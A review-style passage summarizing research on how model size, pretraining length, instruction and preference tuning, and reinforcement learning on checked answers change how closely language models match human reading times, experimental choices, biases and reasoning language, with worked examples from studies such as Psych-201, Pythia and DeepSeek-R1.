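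Comparing generations of models is difficult because newer models are more likely to have the tests in their training data. Researchers could reduce this problem by writing new items after the newest model's training data ends, collecting human answers, and giving the items to that model and every older one still available. No model would then have been trained on the items or the human answers, although newer models might still have been trained on more problems like them.

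## What more pretraining does to the match with human reading

Reading experiments let researchers study pretraining by itself. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers can check whether they slow down at words to which a base model assigns lower probability. They can compare base models that learned from the same text and differ mainly in size, or copies of one model saved at different points in pretraining. Early in pretraining, models get better at predicting both text and reading times. With more training, especially in larger models, their predictions of text keep improving but their predictions of reading times get worse.

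### From surprisal to reading times

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it in context. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. John Hale proposed in 2001 that words with higher surprisal take more effort to read, and Roger Levy developed the theory in 2008.

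In this invented example, someone who doesn't know where Marie Curie was born reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." The second column shows how much longer the reader spends on each word than on a completely predictable one.

| Word | Reader's extra time | Small model's surprisal | Large model's surprisal | Extra time predicted from large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 20 ms | 4 bits | 1 bit | 9 ms |
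| was | 10 ms | 2 bits | 2 bits | 18 ms |
| born | 15 ms | 3 bits | 3 bits | 27 ms |
| in | 5 ms | 1 bit | 1 bit | 9 ms |
| Warsaw | 40 ms | 8 bits | 2 bits | 18 ms |

The large model predicts the sentence much better, with an average surprisal of 1.8 bits against 3.6. But the small model's surprisals fit the reading times exactly, at 5 milliseconds per bit. No single rate fits the large model's surprisals, and the least-squares rate, about 9 milliseconds per bit, predicts times that are too short for "Curie" and "Warsaw" and too long for the other words.

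Researchers measure reading times by tracking people's eyes or by self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each new word. Two collections appear in most of these studies. The Natural Stories Corpus has self-paced reading times from 181 people for ten stories, and the Dundee Corpus has eye-tracking data from ten people for 67 newspaper editorials.

The researchers then fit two regressions. The first predicts reading times from simple features, such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. The second adds the model's surprisal. The increase in log-likelihood from the first to the second measures how much surprisal improves the predictions, so a larger increase means a closer match with readers.

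### The reversal

Studies of fairly small models had found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) gave the first full account of the opposite pattern, which had already appeared in the four GPT-2 models. It added five GPT-Neo and eight OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Within each family and on both collections, the larger models predicted text better and reading times worse. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons, all except GPT-2 on Natural Stories.

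The pattern did not hold between model families. OPT models generally predicted both text and reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size, perhaps because of their training data.

Oh and Schuler then looked for the words on which larger models did worst. Names were among the worst for every model family. Larger models give "Presley" an especially high probability after "Elvis", for example. But earlier experiments found that people take longer over names than over common nouns, apparently because a name brings many associations to mind. Other nouns and adjectives showed a similar pattern. On these words, the surprisals from the largest and smallest models typically differed by more than 2 bits, and the reading times predicted from the larger models were too short.

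The predicted reading times were too long for some function words, including conjunctions and modal verbs such as "could". Models of different sizes gave these words similar surprisals, but larger models give lower surprisals overall. The regression for a larger model therefore assigns more time to each bit of surprisal, as in the Curie example, and overestimates how long people take to read easy words.

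Oh and Schuler's explanation is that larger models memorize more sequences from their training data. Other researchers had shown that larger GPT-Neo models reproduce more of their training text word for word. The explanation fits the errors on names, though Oh and Schuler did not test whether the models had memorized the phrases that caused those errors.

The models might also have seen the test stories and editorials during training, which is the kind of contamination discussed in the previous section. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, found relatively little overlap between five collections of reading data and two pretraining datasets. Larger models still predicted reading times worse than smaller ones when their training text barely overlapped with the test texts, so contamination doesn't explain the reversal.

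### When the match starts to decline

Testing only finished models can't show whether their size or their long training worsens the match with human reading. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler therefore used published copies of eight Pythia models saved during training. The models had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. They report that most of the models matched human reading best after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of their training, when there was no systematic difference between large and small models. By the end of training, each larger model matched human reading worse than the next smaller one.

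Size therefore seems to worsen the match with human reading mainly by letting a model learn more from long training. When Oh and Schuler trained even smaller models, the match did not decline for the smallest ones, but it was never as good as it was for somewhat larger models.

Much of what the larger models learn late in training concerns rare words. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, divided the words in four collections of reading data into five groups by how common they are. In all four collections, larger models' disadvantage in matching readers was greatest for the rarest fifth. The Pythia models first learned to predict common words. Learning rarer ones then improved the match with readers until about 2 billion tokens of training, after which the models, especially the larger ones, predicted rare words too well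 to match readers as closely.

To find out how larger models predict rare words so well, Oh and colleagues gave the models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. The larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones, so they had been using distant context more. But even with nine tokens, the larger models still predicted better, so they must also have learned stronger associations between nearby words.

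The figure of 2 billion tokens seems to be specific to how the Pythia models were trained. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) trained small models with different batch sizes, so the models processed different amounts of text between parameter updates. The models best matched human readers at very different points in training, but usually around when certain attention heads formed. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier words affect a prediction. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability that the same word will follow it again.

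Switching off individual heads in trained models had no consistent effect on the match with readers. In a second experiment, Aoyama and Wilcox discouraged specialized heads from forming during training, which reduced the later decline in the match but often did not prevent it. They suggest that forming these heads changes what the model learns afterwards. The evidence for a causal effect comes from models with only two layers, and one of their four reading collections did not show the link in timing.

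### Superhuman knowledge and memory

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the reversal to two abilities in which models surpass human readers. One is long-term memory of the training data. By the age of 12, an English-speaking child has typically encountered at most 100 million words, while developers have trained models such as Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, and models retain more of their training text than people do of what they read. In Oh and Linzen's example, "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", a large model is likely to predict the last word, which many readers never knew or have forgotten.

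They also cite work by Škrjanec and Demberg on text from specialized fields such as biology and physics. Some extra training on such text improved a model's predictions of how people with expertise in the field read, but too much made them worse. We would expect this if a model predicts reading best when its knowledge is close to the reader's.

The other ability is short-term memory of the text being read. Nearly all current language models use a design called the Transformer, which keeps every earlier word available, up to a limit that can reach millions of words. Oh and Linzen list several ways this could make models differ from people.

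- When a passage appears twice, models give the repeated words probabilities near 1. People predict them less accurately, and they don't speed up as much as they would if they remembered the passage word for word.
- People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they connect the verb with the nearer noun. Transformers make this mistake much less often.
- People often struggle with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Models predict only mild difficulty, possibly because they can keep several readings of the sentence open at once.

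Several experiments found that models match reading times better when researchers limit them to a few recent words or make them give recent words more weight. However, in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) report that a humanlike fleeting memory helped Transformers learn language but made their predictions of reading times worse. Perfect access to earlier words can't by itself explain the effect of size, because small Transformers have it too. The experiment with shortened contexts suggests that larger models differ in how much they use that access.

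Oh and Linzen propose several remedies for long-term memory:

- training models on amounts of text closer to what a person encounters, as entrants in the BabyLM Challenge do with 100 million words or fewer
- giving a model partial credit during training for words close in meaning to the correct one, so that it also expects other cities where the text says "Tupelo"
- removing facts that most readers don't know from a trained model

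For short-term memory, they suggest making earlier phrases fade or interfere with one another, or returning to recurrent networks, an older design that must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size summary.

They call the evidence for their account preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. They recommend experiments in which researchers measure how long people take to read a fact and also ask whether they already knew it. If their account is right, the mismatch at "Tupelo" should be much smaller for readers who know where Elvis was born.

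### Predictions from the middle of a model

A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers normally take its probabilities from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also took probabilities from every earlier layer by applying the model's final output step directly to each one. They tested 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families on 15 datasets of reading times and brain responses.

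The table shows the average improvement in fit from adding surprisal, for different parts of the models. The values are multiplied by 1,000 and are comparable only within a row. In the Maze task, participants choose which of two words can continue the sentence, and the researchers time each choice.

| | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, eye tracking | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
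| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze task | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

Early and middle layers matched ordinary reading better than the last layers, while late layers were better for the slower Maze task with the same stories. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models on average matched people at least as well as smaller ones.

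Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favors larger models, because they have more layers to choose from. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because in models with at least a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the internal layers did better than the best last layer in the same family. For some Pythia models, though, few or none did on the Dundee data.

Intermediate layers therefore restore the match with human reading on most of the English data. Even with these layers, larger models did worse on the Maze task with Natural Stories and in several of the 13 languages tested with multilingual models.

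The intermediate layers also seem to match human reading better than the last layer because they predict text less well. Predictions from early layers resemble those of a simple program that uses only the previous word, and the gains over the last layer were larger for long and rare words. These results fit Oh and Linzen's explanation. A large model's intermediate layers can make less informed predictions that resemble a reader's, even when its final probabilities do not.

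### What a better fit can show

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object to ranking models by how well they predict reading times. They compared three models of similar size, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, with people's guesses at the last word of a sentence. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated closely (0.92), but the two models computed them differently across their layers. A close fit therefore doesn't show how a model reached its predictions or why it resembles people.

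They make the same complaint about Oh and Linzen's remedies. Adjusting a model until it matches reading times may produce a good match without improving our understanding of reading. This objection matters less when the question is whether successive models' predictions are moving toward or away from readers' predictions, since answering it doesn't require the models to explain how people read.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also point to an error in Natural Stories. Its maintainers announced in May 2025 that the self-paced reading times in the original release were misaligned by one position, so researchers had been matching each word's surprisal with a neighboring word's reading time. This affects the studies from 2022 to 2024. The reversal also appears in the eye-tracking collections, so it doesn't depend on the faulty data. But it is troubling that surprisal seemed to predict reading times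 so well when matched with the wrong words. This may be because a difficult word often slows people down on the next word too.

### Writers know more than readers

Pretraining trains a model to predict what writers wrote. Up to a point, this takes the same knowledge that shapes what readers expect, such as grammar, common words and familiar phrases. After that, a model can improve only by using knowledge that many readers lack. A biographer, for example, may have spent a day checking the name of a birthplace that a reader passes over in a fraction of a second. Pretraining data combines the knowledge of millions of writers, many of whom had time to look things up and revise. A model that learns to predict them all will predict the next word better than any one reader.

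The decline may not continue indefinitely. In the Pythia models, the match with human readers changed relatively little after about 17 billion tokens. These studies used fairly old models, trained on far less text than Qwen3, so we can't tell from them how far the match has declined in the largest recent base models.

The finding concerns reading and may not hold for choices and judgments. In a reading study, the model predicts the writer's words, and the researcher compares its surprisal with people's reading times. When a model instead predicts which gamble a participant will choose, a better prediction is by definition a closer match to the participant's behavior. Knowing more about how people behave can then help, and newer Qwen base models did predict the responses in Psych-201 better than older ones.

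## What instruction and preference training does to the match with human behavior

Most people use, and most researchers test, language models that have gone through post-training. In most direct comparisons with base models, these models match human behavior less closely. The difference is small on average but much larger on some tasks, and on a few kinds of task post-training improves the match.

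### The loss across hundreds of experiments

The broadest evidence comes from Psych-201, which contains nearly 26 million responses. Binz and colleagues built it from transcripts of experiments that researchers sent in after a public call on social media. In one experiment, people see strings such as "bunkpunk" and "seaplane" and press one key for a real word and another for an invented one. In others, they choose between lotteries, play economic games, learn which of several slot machines pays best, or judge moral dilemmas.

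Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on held-out participants. For each experiment, they expressed the difference in negative log-likelihood between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's d, then averaged over experiments. The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a randomly drawn score from the post-trained model is worse than one from the base model, assuming the scores are normally distributed. A value of 50% means no difference.

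| | Average loss (d) | Chance of a worse score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 | 53% |
| Reasoning | 0.14 | 54% |
| Vision | 0.07 | 52% |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2 | 0.02 | 51% |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 | 55% |

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, and all of these effects are smaller than that. But the loss is very consistent, since the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The best model overall was also a base model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. Its score of 1.557 is equivalent to giving every human response a probability of about 21%. Qwen has not released base models that large in its latest generations.

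If anything, the test format favored the post-trained models. Assistants normally receive text wrapped in a chat template, which marks who is speaking. Binz and colleagues left the template out for their main results because it made the instruction-tuned models even worse at predicting human behavior. The drop was largest in the Qwen3 family.

The labels in the table are inexact because Binz and colleagues compared finished models, and developers often apply several kinds of post-training before they release one. The figure for instruction tuning probably includes some effect of preference training. The Qwen base models improved while the gap in that family grew, so newer Qwen assistants don't necessarily match people less closely than older ones.

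Post-training lowered the match in every domain of psychology in the dataset, with the largest drops in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they learned to predict human language, and that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts people use when they reason. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither.

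Telling the model about the participant did not recover the loss. Binz and colleagues put an interview before the transcript, covering the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores where available. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. The interview helped no more in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. This was a hard test for persona prompts, because the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses, which may be more informative than their age.

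### Games with a history and games without one

Shapira and colleagues found much larger differences in games where two players deal with each other repeatedly. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developer on 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
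- In persuasion, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to talk a buyer into a purchase, 20 times in a row.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can walk away to deal with someone else.
- The repeated matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. People played ten rounds of each.

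Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the game so far, then checked which model in each pair gave probabilities that correlated more closely with people's decisions. They dropped comparisons in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted answers or both models predicted poorly. That left 235 of 480 possible comparisons. The base model correlated more closely in 213 of them and the post-trained model in 22.

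They then ran the same comparison on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once and on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. The table lists wins for base models first and for post-trained models second.

| | Whole game | First round only | From the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |
| Negotiation | 25 to 1 | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
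| Repeated matrix games | 81 to 13 | – | – |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 to 57 | – | – |
| Lotteries | 28 to 62 | – | – |

Post-trained models predicted people better than base models did in all 12 types of one-shot game, on lotteries, and in the opening round of bargaining, which has the same rules and players as the rounds where base models did better. General damage from post-training therefore can't fully explain the base models' success, because a model that had simply forgotten part of what it learned about people should do worse everywhere. The first-round results for persuasion and negotiation are weak evidence for this argument, because margins of 30 to 23 and 39 to 33 could easily be chance.

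Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between how people should behave and how they do. In a single game against a stranger, people behave roughly as they should under game theory. Their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. Over several rounds, people start to punish, forgive, bluff and build reputations, and predictions that they will behave sensibly become less accurate.

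A narrower kind of damage could still play a part, since post-training might make a model worse at using the longer transcripts of somebody else's game that come with later rounds. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the base models' advantage comes from modeling the opponent, from using the history, or from the unfamiliarity of the situations.

Differences in prompt format do not explain the base models' advantage. Base models still won about five to one when both models received the same plain text and when both received the chat template. Changing the instructions also made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 when the prompt told the model to predict what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when it gave the model a selfish character.

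The advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. All the pairs in both studies are open-weight, and we can't check whether the advantage keeps growing in the leading closed models because their base versions are not public.

The two studies seem to disagree about lotteries. Post-training lowered the match on risky choices in Psych-201, yet Shapira and colleagues' post-trained models predicted lottery choices better. Differences in how the studies measure the match probably explain part of this. Negative log-likelihood heavily penalizes overconfident predictions, while a correlation mostly reflects whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with people's choices. Shapira and colleagues also compared the models with the share of about 30 people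 who chose each lottery, whereas Psych-201 tests how well models predict one person's next response, often after many earlier trials.

### Sharpening and shifting

Shapira and colleagues explain their results with a formula that shows how preference training could either make a model overconfident or lead it to favor a different answer than people do.

Preference training usually pursues two aims at once. It raises the average reward, and it penalizes the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with. Call the starting probability of an answer π₀(x), its reward r(x), and the strength of the penalty β. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another no longer helps. This requires r(x) − β · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) to be the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability π(x) gives

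π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This formula, often called an exponential tilt, multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The sign ∝ means that the results must then be rescaled to add up to one.

In a hypothetical example, people choose among three options with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the starting model matches them exactly. Training then rewards one option with r/β = 2, which multiplies its probability by e², about 7.4, before rescaling.

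| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Average negative log-likelihood | People who choose the model's top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 50% |
| Reward for option 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.46 | 50% |
| Reward for option 2 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 1.50 | 30% |

Rewarding option 1 sharpens the distribution, so the model still favors the most common human choice but gives the other options too little probability. If option 2 is rewarded instead, the distribution shifts and the model favors an option most people don't choose. The two models have almost the same negative log-likelihood, and only the last column distinguishes them.

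Binz and colleagues made the same check on the Psych-201 experiments that had a fixed set of options. In all three model families, the model's most probable answer matched people's answers less often after post-training. Sharpening the predictions alone would have left the most probable answer unchanged, so post-training must have changed it on some questions. The check doesn't show how much of the total loss comes from these changes and how much from overconfidence.

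A small reward can cause a shift when people are divided. In the example, option 2 overtakes option 1 when r/β exceeds 0.51. If people had split 90% to 10%, r/β would have to exceed 2.2. Raising the sampling temperature can't undo a shift.

In a repeated game, someone whose partner has just betrayed them may well retaliate, and a base model's training data includes plenty of retaliation. If raters prefer forgiving replies, the formula implies that preference training would raise the probability of forgiveness, and the model would then underestimate how often people retaliate.

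Nobody has tested this account directly. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure how any reward model scores retaliation. They compared finished models, so they can't separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning, to which the formula doesn't apply. The formula also describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

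Post-training has often increased human biases in models, so it does not always push them toward normative answers. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases.

The certainty effect is a shift in people's choices between gambles when one prize becomes certain. People tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. When both probabilities are multiplied by four, they tend to choose the certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. The score in the table is how much more often a model picks the smaller prize when it is certain than when it is not.

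Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. The score here is a model's accuracy on arguments where common knowledge points to the right answer, minus its accuracy on arguments that use made-up words. Both scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model leans the same way people do.

| | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
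|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had only instruction tuning, so these biases can appear without preference training. The third bias, the decoy effect, was less consistent. People become more likely to choose a product when a clearly worse version of it, the decoy, is added to the list. Flan-T5 showed this effect when the decoy was a worse version of the cheaper product, but the reverse when it was a worse version of the more expensive one, because the model nearly always chose the expensive product anyway.

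A base model can score near zero without reasoning well, because a model that can't follow the question won't react to its content. On the decoy questions, the base version of davinci picked the last option almost every time. Within the GPT-3 family, the models that judged the arguments more accurately were also more biased. Some of the biases may therefore have already been in the base models, hidden by their failure to do the task.

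One result supports this. When Itzhak and colleagues showed the base version of Mistral a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. But the other base models' scores stayed low.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) looked for the origin of such biases by swapping two instruction datasets between two base models, OLMo and T5. They trained each model on each dataset three times with different random settings, then measured 32 biases in every resulting model and checked which models had similar bias profiles.

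Models that shared a base model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. On a clustering score from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03, and random grouping 0.01, so even the base-model groups were far from distinct. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that tuning increases bias, because the swap only compares tuned models with one another. It can explain why two assistants have different biases, but it can't show whether they had those biases before tuning. The two base models, OLMo and T5, also differ in architecture as well as pretraining.

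OLMo is an exception to the pattern in the table above. Instruction tuning raised its belief bias on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53, but lowered it on valid ones from 0.04 to −0.32 and moved its certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13. Tuning can therefore move a model toward a human bias or into the opposite bias, depending on the starting model.

Itzhak and colleagues tested no people in either study, so a higher score shows only that the model is biased in the same direction as people. Davinci-003's certainty score of 0.67 could be closer to the human level than the base model's 0.00, or it could exaggerate the human bias, as models did in Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas.

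### Survey wording and reading times

The wording of survey questions affects people's answers in many known ways. For example, people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and they answer differently when a question uses "forbid" instead of "not allow". Typos make little difference. A humanlike model's answers should therefore change with the wording but not with typos.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions, covering five ways that wording or format affects people's answers and three kinds of misspelling. No model showed all five effects, and misspellings changed every model's answers. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 came closest to human behavior.

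The chat versions of Llama 2, which had gone through instruction tuning and RLHF, generally reacted less than the base versions to the changes that sway people, except when a middle option such as "kept about as is" was removed. People then move to the mild options on either side, and the chat models did this more than the base models. The chat models also reacted more to the misspellings, by 81% on average where both versions reacted significantly. Tjuatja and colleagues found no clear effect of instruction tuning alone.

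A model that had simply become more rational would ignore both leading wording and typos. The chat models had become less sensitive to changes that affect people and more sensitive to changes that don't, such as misspellings, so better reasoning alone doesn't explain the shift.

The evidence on reading is weaker than later papers suggest. Binz and colleagues cite *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) for the claim that base models predict reading times better than instruction-tuned ones, but the paper's results are mixed. Surprisal from the tuned model fit reading times better than surprisal from its base model in 8 of 14 comparisons and worse in 6. The fit improved with tuning for both Falcon models and worsened for both GPT-3.5 models, while the effect for Llama 2 varied with model size and reading dataset. For two related measures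 of the model's uncertainty before each word, the fit worsened more often than it improved.

Kuribayashi and colleagues have a stronger result, which accounts for how well each model predicts text. Tuning usually made models worse at predicting ordinary text, and base models that are worse at this tend to match human readers more closely. But in 32 of 34 comparisons, the tuned models matched readers less closely than would be expected of base models that predict text equally well.

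Asking a tuned model to complete each sentence as simply as possible improved its match with human behavior, but smaller base models given no instruction still matched better.

### Training on what people did

When researchers train a model on how people actually respond, its match with human behavior improves. The assistants in these studies learned instead to give replies that people want, so the results don't show that further training must make a model less humanlike.

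In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models to reproduce how 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or college graduates, had answered 3,229 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They used base models because earlier work had found that these predict opinions better than instruction-tuned ones, a difference that Shapira and colleagues call dramatic.

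On new topics, training lowered the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative method. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of real respondents would score about 0.031, which means much of the gap remained. The improvement was about as large on a survey by a different organization.

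The training also taught the model to tell groups apart. Before this training, naming a level of education in the prompt did not move Llama 2's predictions toward the answers of people with that education. Afterwards it did, even for levels that were not in the training data. Persona prompts may therefore fail partly because ordinary training gives a model few examples that connect a description of a group to that group's answers.

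*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to reading times, training models so that their surprisal would predict how long people spend on each word. The models' fit to reading times improved, but they became worse at predicting text and at standard language tasks.

The broadest case is Centaur, the model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues tested it on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, and it matched people more closely than before that training, by an average d of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger, but it is probably larger than the average loss of 0.11 from instruction tuning.

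What a model is trained to predict or rewarded for therefore matters more than whether it is trained further. But Centaur was trained only to predict what participants would do. Binz and colleagues call for post-training that makes a model useful while preserving the base model's match with human behavior, and neither Centaur nor the survey models had to do both.

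## What reinforcement learning on checked answers does to reasoning

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers instead of replies that people wrote or liked, so human writing influences the result mainly through the model that training starts from. The resulting model can differ from people in how it words its reasoning, how it solves a problem, and what it finally answers, and any of these can change without the others. For example, a solution that mixes Chinese and English may still use a textbook method and reach the answer a good student would give.

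### How the training works

The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes one such procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped instruction tuning, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.
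2. A program checked the final answers, for example by comparing them with known solutions or running the model's code on test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers.
3. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. This gave the attempt's "advantage".
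4. The algorithm raised the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowered it for the rest.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

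R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its reasoning also became much longer, and partway through training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when reconsidering a step.

Each attempt has a single advantage, which applies to all of its text. Training therefore also strengthens anything else that a successful attempt happens to contain, such as a needless repetition or a word from another language. We can see why by writing out the probability that the model answers correctly:

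P(correct) = sum over all possible reasoning texts of P(reasoning) × P(correct answer given that reasoning)

The reasoning affects the reward only through the answer that follows it. Two texts that lead to the right answer equally often earn the same reward on average, even if one reads strangely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use this to prove that rewarding correct answers sets no limit on how far a model can drift from human language. Supervised training on a fixed set of worked solutions does set a limit, because the model must keep giving those solutions a reasonable probability. Neither proof shows how much drift to expect in practice, and Sullivan and Koller note that a supervised model could drift further than a reinforcement-trained one on the same task.

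Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't establish a conflict between accuracy and readability, because their measure of drift includes the final answer. In the invented bat-and-ball example, Model X's negative log-likelihood of 3.23 exceeds the minimum of 0.90 by 2.33, which is its drift by this kind of measure. If X gave each wrong answer a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, its drift would rise to about 5.5, even if it explained every step in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in the proof could come from the answers, but they argue that if correct answers followed humanlike but mistaken reasoning, the words of that reasoning would have changed their meaning. However, a model could also write correct reasoning in ordinary words, as a mathematics teacher does.

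### What holds the reasoning near human text

The starting model strongly influences the result because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model makes. At first, those attempts reflect the probabilities it learned from mostly human text, so most of the successful ones will read like human solutions.

Developers can also penalize drift from the starting model, as in preference training. DeepSeek set the strength of this penalty, β, to 0.001. By the exponential tilt formula from the previous section, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would multiply an attempt's probability by e to the power 1,000 before rescaling. A penalty this weak does almost nothing to preserve wrong answers, including the ones people commonly give.

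But every correct attempt gets the same factor, so the ratios between correct attempts don't change. If the base model is 100 times more likely to write a correct solution in plain English than in an odd shorthand, the ideal result keeps that ratio. In theory, what the base model learned from human text still determines how correct solutions read. Real training uses a limited number of samples and may not preserve the ratio. The penalty measures distance from a reference model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the drift from the base model, but it didn't measure how far the finished model had moved from it.

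Developers can keep reasoning readable more effectively by rewarding readability directly or by training the model on readable examples. DeepSeek did both after finding that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

### DeepSeek's correction and the mixing of languages

To train DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside account, these included R1-Zero's own reasoning, filtered and then corrected by human annotators. DeepSeek then trained the model on these examples and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek later removed mixed-language reasoning from a larger set of about 600,000 examples. Because R1's chatty, humanlike reasoning comes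 partly from deliberate correction, it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces such a style by itself.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured language mixing at different stages of training, using Chinese and English versions of 500 mathematics problems. They didn't count formulas as a change of language. The table shows the results for the Chinese versions. The QwQ models are reasoning models from the Qwen team.

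| | Problems with a language switch | Average switches per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 |
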